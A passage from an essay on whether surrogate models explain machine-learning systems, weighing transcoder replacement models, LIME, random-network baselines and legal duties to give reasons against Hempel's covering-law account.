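The penalty keeps most features inactive on any given token. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which an average of about 88 were active per token.

The model with its MLPs swapped out in this way is called a replacement model. Its most probable next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original predicted the right token with a probability below 80 per cent. Errors also build up, since each layer works from the slightly wrong outputs of earlier layers. Such figures depend heavily on the model and the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which used different transcoders and prompts, reports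 agreement on 98.7 per cent of tokens for the replacement of a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, along with some scaling factors. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. The local replacement model gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

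The researchers then draw a graph of how the active features influence one another and the output. In one example, the model has to complete the acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N. Features for the word "Digital" activate features for saying D, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These letter features activate a feature for saying "DAG", the model's answer.

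### Does a derivation with error terms explain?

The exact match sounds impressive, but the lender's surrogate can achieve it too. The linear formula for the product puts an applicant with scores of 3 and 6 exactly at the cut-off, so it would approve her. Adding an error term corrects this:

```
formula's estimate       4 × (3 + 6) − 16   =  20
lender's product         3 × 6              =  18
error term               18 − 20            =  −2

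estimate + error term    20 − 2             =  18      refuse
```

The refusal now follows from true premises. But we could calculate the error term only because we already knew the product, and the estimate cancels out when we add the error term to it. A formula that gave 1,000 for every applicant would match the product just as exactly with an error term of −982. The exact match is therefore no evidence for the formula, and anyone who knows the product can explain the refusal without the formula. The dispensability argument thus applies to the estimate as it did to the water.

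A derivation with an unexplained remainder can still have value. Hempel and Oppenheim never required an explanation to explain its own premises, and the argument about the copper rod doesn't explain why someone heated it. The remainder is a problem only if the conclusion depends on its exact size. For the applicant who scores 4 on both, we can derive the refusal from the formula and its known margin of 1, without knowing her exact error. For the applicant with scores of 3 and 6, the formula alone predicts approval, but the error term reverses the result.

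By this standard, a replacement model could explain an output if researchers knew how large its errors can be on prompts of a certain kind and could show that errors of that size would not change the output. The exact match on one prompt does not establish this, and neither does the replacement giving the right token without error terms, since it might do so by luck.

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much the error terms contribute. In their graphs, error terms influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back in the graph to the words of the prompt, and the completeness score gives partial credit for paths that an error interrupts. For one prompt, the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports average scores of 0.617 and 0.902 for a newer design on 100 prompts, so nearly two fifths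 of the influence still starts from errors.

A score of 0.61 doesn't amount to a partial explanation in Hempel's sense. Freud's account of his slip at least implied that it would belong to the class of slips expressing his wish, though that class is wider than the one he wanted to explain. Tracing 61 per cent of the influence on a token implies nothing about which tokens were possible. The untraced 39 per cent might make no difference to the token or might determine it.

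Error terms sometimes clearly matter. When someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software in scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but almost all the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier study of circuits, small groups of features that together perform a task. In that study, removing the error terms severely disrupted the model, and the circuits that the researchers interpreted scored only 0.21 for "faithfulness". This measures how far a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, so it is closer to what "fidelity" means here.

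The copied attention patterns raise a similar problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature that had marked B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this skips the interesting part, how the model knew that 1945 was correct. That step depends on attention, but the local replacement model takes the attention patterns as given. The deduction is valid, but its premises already contain part of what needed explaining, as with Hempel's soap bubbles that expanded because they "expanded and then receded".

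### Whether the replacement takes the same steps

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs does not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they check the mechanisms by intervening on the original model. If the graph shows one feature activating another, suppressing the first in the original model should weaken the second. Across many pairs of features, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated, but the differences grew over further layers. These results are evidence that the graphs capture part of the process, at least between nearby layers.

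These tests are more useful than a fidelity score because they check counterfactuals, which a law has to support. Suppose engineers could change the product calculated by the lender's computer just before the computer compares it with 20. Changing the product from 16 to 25 would turn the applicant's refusal into an approval, as the exact rule implies. The sum rule implies nothing about that change because it doesn't use the product.

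A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread constructs simple cases in which a transcoder matches the original model at every layer but takes different steps. Matching at every layer may still make it more likely that the steps are the same. The note compares this to sorting, where two programs whose memory matches after every step are probably the same program.

Cross-layer transcoders are particularly prone to skipping steps in a model's mechanism, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to much later ones. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to" and compared two kinds of replacement. When each layer had its own transcoder, the graph contained a chain of seven steps through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder compressed these into features in the first layer and hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen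 and Denmark strengthened each other. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model contains that loop, the graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, shows the problem in a small logical network whose workings the researchers knew in advance. The transcoder replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations. For example, a network might check whether a and b agree, check whether c and d agree, and then compare the two results. A surrogate could give the same answers by recognising each combination of all four values directly, without ever computing whether a and b agree. A likely cause is the penalty for active features, since a shortcut needs fewer of them.

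*Cross-Layer Transcoders* also raises a problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness. A transcoder is trained to match the original model's values at every layer, which is roughly what the definition requires. If it can match them while connecting them differently, the definition also needs a condition on which values depend on which.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) also used a model with known components. A transcoder reproduced the MLP's output with a normalised error of only 0.01, but the directions in which its features pushed the output had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones. A sparse autoencoder, an older tool that learns to reconstruct a model's internal values, reached 0.465. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features closely resemble individual units of the original MLP. The features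 that don't resemble any unit did not help to explain the model's behaviour on particular inputs, and they were less likely to reappear when the transcoder was retrained from a different random start.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to match both the original's output and how that output changes with the input. The lender's linear formula shows why this has to cover many inputs. At (4,4), an extra point on either score raises both the true product and the formula's estimate by 4, so the changes match. At (3,6), an extra income point raises the product by 6 and an extra repayment point raises it by 3, but the formula still gives 4 for both. Matching the changes everywhere would rule out the formula, but not a table that lists the right product for every pair, even though a table doesn't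 multiply either.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse that stands in for a human patient. If the comparison holds, the replacement is an analogical model, and any explanation has to come from laws about the original. The interference tests partly answer this criticism, because researchers run them on the original model. If suppressing a feature's direction there has the predicted effect on many prompts, the result supports a general claim about the original, which can then serve as a premise in an explanation.

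### Surrogates for networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would succeed by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks make comparable mistakes. It collects studies in which several of these methods, including sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits, produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

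*The Dead Salmons* treats every explanation as a surrogate fitted to the network. Researchers choose which questions about the network the surrogate must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The questions can be about outputs alone or about the effects of changing a unit inside the network. These choices depend on the researchers' purposes, but once they are made, which surrogate does best is a matter of fact. Hempel similarly distinguished the question a listener happens to ask from whether an answer explains.

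A good surrogate for a trained network should do better than one fitted in the same way to a random network. *The Dead Salmons* turns this into a test. If B is the number of random copies of the network, then

```
p = (1 + number of random copies whose surrogate scores
         at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)
```

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

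The first experiment used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal values. The network was BERT, an early language model, and the probes had to tell whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Someone who compared them only with guessing would have credited the trained network with a result that an untrained one also gives.

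When probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. *The Dead Salmons* explains that much of this information is already present in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The result was more positive in a third experiment, where probes on Pythia-160m, another small language model, had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The first representation of the words accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers the gap between trained and random was far too large to be chance, so the trained network had learned something about geography beyond what the words supplied.

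The lender's sum rule would easily pass a test of this kind. If someone randomly shuffled the lender's 58 approvals and 42 refusals among the 100 pairs, the best rule based on the sum would match only about 60. The actual rule matches 86, so it reflects a real pattern in the lender's decisions, even though the lender doesn't add. *The Dead Salmons* accepts that beating a random network is "a low bar" and considers non-identifiability the deeper problem, meaning that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well.

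A simple example is a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. One surrogate uses only A, another uses only B, and a third uses both. All three give the right output for every input, but only the third describes the network correctly. Choosing the simplest surrogate would rule out the third and wouldn't settle which of the other two to use.

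We can tell which surrogate is correct by intervening on the network. If we force A to be 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the surrogate that uses only B predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the surrogate that uses only A in the same way. Only the surrogate that uses both units predicts the output correctly in both tests. This works because we know in advance which two units to test. In a large network, the backup routes may operate only in some contexts, and finding the changes that would reveal them is still an open problem.

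## If a surrogate is not an explanation, can it still give understanding?

A surrogate that follows only one of a network's two routes to its output misdescribes the network, but someone who studies the surrogate still learns about a real route. Some philosophers think this kind of partial success is what matters. Because they accept that most surrogates contain falsehoods, they either drop the requirement that explanations be true or stop calling surrogates explanations. Many engineers do neither. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes the usual practice, which is to interpret the surrogate in place of the original model if their outputs are similar enough.

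### The rationalisation objection

A manager who rejects a candidate on a whim and later cites a gap in her CV is rationalising. Some critics think that surrogates offer the same kind of substitute reason. Their argument is:

1. A surrogate computes its output in a different way from the target model.
2. It also gives a different output in some cases.
3. A model with both of these faults probably gives little understanding of why the target produced its output.
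4. So surrogates probably give little understanding of their targets.

In a 2022 reply, the philosopher Will Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because idealised scientific models have both faults and scientists still learn a lot from them. One of his examples is vampire bats, which have to feed every night and sometimes give blood to a bat that found none. A biologist modelled this sharing as a game in which two players meet repeatedly and do best by returning favours, and so showed how it could evolve. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No real bat population is like that, but the assumptions make it easier to see how a bat can gain in the long run by sharing.

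Fleisher thinks LIME idealises a network in a similar way. According to Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), Fleisher gives three reasons: LIME's linear model is simple, it flags the features that make a difference, and it focuses on one causal pattern in the network. He mentions a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies. LIME highlighted the snow in the background, which suggested that the classifier would fail on a wolf photographed in summer.

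Fleisher argues only that LIME and similar methods do not fail in principle. He accepts that simplicity alone proves nothing, since anyone can write a simple false model. He also accepts that these methods often disagree and that people can manipulate them, so successful uses may be rare.

He is right about the third premise. The sum rule adds the two scores where the lender multiplies them, and it is wrong about 14 of the 100 pairs of scores, but it still supplies a true reason for refusing the applicant who scored 4 on both. However, this doesn't show that any particular surrogate gives understanding. Elgin and Sober's defence of harmless idealisations requires knowing roughly how much error an idealisation introduces. Physicists know this for the ideal gas law, but people who use LIME often have no such estimate.

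In the wolf case, LIME helps the developer learn that snow affects the output, which she can check by editing the photographs. Hempel allowed that analogies can guide discovery in the same way, so he and Fleisher could agree about everything that happened and differ only over whether to call LIME's output an explanation. Fleisher counts information about causal patterns as an explanation if it helps its audience understand, while Hempel requires an argument that implies the result. They would disagree about more than the word "explanation" if the developer checked nothing and took LIME's linear formula to be the reason for the classification. Fleisher could then say that she has some understanding of the classification, but Hempel would say that she is relying on a false premise.

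### Understanding as an ability

Páez agrees with Rudin that surrogates are always false. He concludes that researchers should stop calling them explanations and aim for "understandable AI" instead. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt to show what understanding adds to knowledge. A student may correctly answer that carbon dioxide causes global warming without understanding why the planet is warming. To understand why, she has to grasp how the gas causes warming, which requires some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

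Páez judges whether someone understands a model by what they can do. They should be able to work out what would happen if things were different, and perhaps fix, improve or exploit a system. Hempel treated understanding as a matter of psychology, but Páez's version is more than a feeling, because other people can test it. Someone who feels enlightened by a surrogate but then predicts the model badly has not understood the model.

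One of his examples supports Rudin's position better than his own. He cites short lists of if-then rules that estimated stroke risk about as well as several less readable models trained on the same data. But researchers, including Rudin, had fitted these rules to patients' records, not to another model's outputs. The rules therefore replace an opaque model, as Rudin recommends, rather than act as a surrogate for one.

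The choice of test matters because someone can understand the lender well enough to predict most of its decisions but not well enough to advise the people it refuses. Someone who has learned only the sum rule, for example, will correctly predict the lender's decision for 86 of the 100 pairs. Suppose she has to tell refused applicants whether one more point for income would get them a loan. The sum rule implies that it would for all seven applicants whose scores sum to 8, from (1,7) to (7,1), but the lender would approve only two of them, the ones who start from (3,5) and (4,4).

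Páez could accept this, since he thinks understanding comes in degrees and different people need different amounts of it. But then the claim "this surrogate gives understanding" is incomplete until someone names a task and checks that people who have seen the surrogate can do it.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez (2024) develops the idea by comparing very simple surrogates, such as short decision trees, with the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and unrealistic representations from which we can still learn something. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, represents a city as a grid on which people move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Páez notes that toy models and detailed models of segregation are both about cities, whereas a toy surrogate is about another model. He also limits the idea to models whose inputs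 mean something to the user, such as income rather than a single pixel.

Another difference weakens the comparison between surrogates and toy models. Páez notes that scientific toy models need not approximate anything, and nobody would use Schelling's grid to predict where a particular family will live. Surrogates are meant to approximate their targets, and a loan applicant who sees one will probably use it to work out what would have got her the loan, so she needs it to be accurate about people like her.

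If a toy surrogate only gives newcomers a rough idea of a model, it offers the kind of help Kelvin and Lodge valued in mechanical analogies. Hempel thought this help was real but depended on the listener. Páez doesn't claim that surrogates explain in Hempel's sense, so the two agree here. Páez disagrees with people who still call surrogates explanations.

### When a distortion counts as an idealisation

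Sullivan accepts that false models can be valuable, but she doesn't think this excuses every falsehood. In 2021 a Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution and, to save computing time, assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The assumption overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed it. The ideal gas law is false too, but its falsehoods don't distort the comparisons physicists use it to make.

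Sullivan's framework, SIDEs, is meant to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. Before the developers of a method can claim the excuse of idealisation, they have to show four things:

1. The explanation has a definite purpose that suits the situation.
2. The method follows a recognised practice of idealising, and there is a reason to use that practice for this purpose.
3. The method passes tests that express the standards of that practice.
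4. The people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and its limits.

The purpose matters because a good account of a decision can be useless as advice. If an applicant's age made the biggest difference to her refusal, a good account has to mention age, but she can't become younger. Advice should mention things she can change, and it has to be right about the world outside the model. For example, a new job might raise her income but damage her repayment record if she has to move and misses some bills.

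For the second requirement, Sullivan tries out Michael Strevens's minimalist view of idealisation. On this view, a good idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference to the result and distorts only those that don't. The ideal gas law meets this standard when the pressure is low. Physicists can derive a longer equation with any number of corrections for the interactions between particles, and each correction contributes less than the one before.

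Sullivan then suggests three ways to test a surrogate e of a target model b:

```
map            b(x) = e(x) for every input x

elimination    b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of features that
               e treats as irrelevant, where X is all the features

prob           the chosen rule holds with a probability above t
```

LIME fails the map test, as almost any surrogate would. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with its target about 85 per cent of the time and LIME often scored lower. LIME might pass a probabilistic version of the test with a low threshold. Sullivan thinks even a threshold of 0.8 may be too low for someone who wants the actual reason for a decision, although a probable reason might be enough for an engineer looking for faults.

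Elimination is closer to what LIME is for. For the refused applicant with scores of 8 and 2, the linear fit gave income a weight of zero. If "removing" her income score means letting it take any value from 1 to 10, the fit fails, because the lender would approve scores of 10 and 2. The fit passes if the income score can vary only between 7 and 9, the range of the fit.

Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues came close to testing it when they checked whether changing the features left out of an explanation could reverse the output. LIME's explanations often failed this check, which suggests that they sometimes leave out features that can make a difference.

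Sullivan also cites Slack and colleagues, who hid the most important feature from LIME. A dishonest developer can write a program that recognises LIME's artificial variants and treats them differently from real cases. An applicant who relied on LIME could then get a harmless-looking account of a discriminatory decision.

So LIME as a method is not justified as a minimalist idealisation, as Sullivan also concludes. Some of its individual outputs may be justified this way, but someone has to check each one.

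The elimination test can also miss a wrong answer. The lender's sum rule treats both scores as relevant, so there is nothing to remove and the rule passes automatically, even for the pair (3,6), where it gives the wrong answer. Sullivan suggests that a method may have to satisfy both the map and elimination tests.

An explanation that passes elimination in the strict sense lists features that are sufficient for the output, as an abductive explanation does. So when a local explanation passes, its false linear formula can be excused as an idealisation, but the excuse is no longer needed because a true rule can replace the formula.

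### Using several surrogates together

Sullivan considers another defence, which is to use several imperfect models at once. Chemists do this when they describe molecules with two theories whose assumptions conflict, because each is better for some purposes.

The lender's sum rule and decision tree show how this can help. The tree is wrong about 10 pairs of scores and the sum rule about 14, but they agree on 78 pairs and are right about 77 of them. The exception is (6,3), which both approve although the product is only 18. Their agreement is therefore much better evidence of the lender's decision than either surrogate's output alone.

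Agreement between methods is still only evidence. Schuster and Boge argue that several methods may agree and all be wrong, and that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with. They therefore require each method to give consistent results in similar cases before its agreement with other methods counts as evidence. LIME often fails this requirement because its results can change from run to run.

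When surrogates disagree, someone also has to decide which to believe. The sum rule gives a refusal for the applicant with two scores of 4, while the tree gives an approval, and neither surrogate provides a way to choose between them. Sullivan adds that giving people several explanations can confuse them, so this approach may be better suited to engineers auditing a model than to the public.

### What people can do after seeing a surrogate

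If understanding is an ability, experiments should be able to detect it. Páez reports a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which participants saw a system's advice in various situations and had to identify the factor that had decided it. They also had to predict its advice in new situations. Participants who saw only counterfactual examples did no better at either task than those who saw no explanation. Participants who saw rules got better at identifying the decisive factor but not at predicting new advice.

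The study only weakly supports Páez's view, although he uses it to argue for surrogates over counterfactuals. Identifying the factor may require only remembering what the rules mentioned. Predicting new advice is closer to his definition of understanding, and the rules did not improve participants' predictions. An older study he cites, by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), is more favourable because it found that rules taken from decision trees led to better understanding and more trust than counterfactuals did.

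Images are harder to explain with rules. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants saw maps showing which parts of a picture had influenced a neural network. The maps helped them very little in predicting what the network would do with new pictures. Such user studies were also uncommon. Páez cites a 2021 survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included one.

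More recent research has often measured instead whether explanations improve people's decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI system helped people make judgements. In one, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, they had to judge the sentiment of a text, and the explanations added little. These results show that explanations can help when people find a task difficult. But a person can get better at spotting fake reviews without being able to predict how the system will classify the next one.

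Explanations can also increase trust without increasing understanding. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people trust explanations too readily, so even an explanation that follows the field's best practice can deceive them. They demonstrate this in a user study. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces some of the deception to technical limitations and people's own biases rather than to intent.

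*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a related dilemma from a study of fake reviews. Explanations that closely follow a model's internals may seem arbitrary to users, while those that users find helpful may have little to do with what the model did. Asking people whether an explanation was useful cannot show whether it was a helpful surrogate or just a story they liked.

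Testing whether people can apply a surrogate is not enough either. Someone who has learned the lender's sum rule perfectly will predict that the lender approves (3,6). She understands the surrogate, but her prediction is wrong because the surrogate gets this case wrong. An experiment has to compare people's predictions with the target model's outputs, including cases where the surrogate fails.

### Learning about the world from a surrogate

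Scientists often use surrogates for a different reason. A biologist whose network predicts a disease may care much more about the disease than about the network. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) calls a surrogate "a model of a model" and proposes using surrogates to form hypotheses about the processes that produced the data. It stresses that scientists would have to validate such surrogates first.

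Nick Oh defended this use with two ideas in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*. Mediated understanding is a cycle in which scientists use an explanation method to find a possible pattern, test it as a hypothesis, and use the results to guide how they interpret the model next. Bounded factivity means truth within limits that scientists state openly. Hempel could accept both, because the surrogate aids discovery in the cycle, and a claim true within stated limits satisfies the truth condition if the limits are part of the claim.

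Oh also compares surrogates with human experts. Experts often make good decisions, but studies of their attention suggest that they partly reconstruct the reasons they give afterwards. We still rely on experts because of their record, but that record justifies trusting their decisions, not their accounts of how they reached them. Similarly, a network's accuracy is a reason to trust its predictions, but not a surrogate's account of them.

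Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set a stricter limit. They describe a chain of approximations:

```
f  ←  h  ←  g

f    the phenomenon: how outcomes really depend on circumstances
h    the trained model, reliable if its predictions match the outcomes
g    the explanation, faithful if it correctly describes h
```

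Oh and Jin argue that even if the model h is perfectly reliable and the explanation g is perfectly faithful, it doesn't follow that g describes how the phenomenon works. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither condition requires the model to reach its predictions in the same way that the world produces the outcomes.

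Suppose, adapting Salmon's barometer example, that a network predicts storms perfectly from barometer readings, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that it relies on sudden drops. A meteorologist who learned only from the network would not find out what causes storms, however detailed the explanation. To find the cause, she would have to use a theory of the atmosphere or do something outside the network, such as forcing the needle down and seeing that no storm follows.

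Oh and Jin distinguish a strong use of such explanations from a weak one. The strong use claims to show how the phenomenon actually works, and reliability and faithfulness are not enough to support that claim. The weak use offers only a possible account worth investigating. Even the weak use needs outside support, because the network may rely on accidental features of its training data, and nothing in the chain distinguishes these from features that matter in the world.

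This fits Sullivan's argument in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model's complexity does not limit how much people can understand from it. According to Oh and Jin, she thinks understanding depends on suitable links between the model and its subject. Peters argues in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that scientists should not demand certainty, since any inductive conclusion may be wrong, including those people reach without AI. He is right, but certainty would not solve the problem Oh and Jin raise. A meteorologist could be completely certain about how the network uses the barometer and still know nothing about what causes storms.

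A covering-law account gives the same result. To explain a storm, the meteorologist needs laws about storms, and a faithful explanation of the network supplies only general statements about the network. That explanation can still suggest a law about storms for her to test. Hempel thought suggesting hypotheses was the most important use of analogies, so he had already allowed what defenders of the weak use are asking for.

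### Legal duties to give reasons

These distinctions have practical consequences under laws on automated decisions. Páez suggests that toy surrogates could help companies comply with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The regulation requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit too poor. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description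 of every step would be enough. But it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

The judgment doesn't specify how close an approximation has to be, but the words "actually applied" count against presenting a surrogate as the procedure. If the lender told the applicant with two scores of 4 that it had added them, that would be false. It could truthfully tell her that it refuses everyone whose scores sum to 8 or less, but that would describe its decisions, not its procedure. It would do better to tell her, without using a surrogate, that it multiplies the scores and requires a product of at least 20, and that one more point on either score would have got her the loan.

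In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a 2022 circular that this duty applies even if an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify the reasons easily. The Bureau also noted that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

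The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone relying on the circular should check that it is still in force. But the circular only interpreted existing law. The official commentary on the regulation under the Act separately requires the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

This American standard concerns the factors in a decision more than the steps of the calculation. A surrogate that adds the applicant's two scores at least uses the right factors, but the surrogate that counted a southern address against people does not. A lender that relied on the second surrogate and gave "your address" as its reason would not meet the standard, even if the surrogate closely matched the lender's past decisions.
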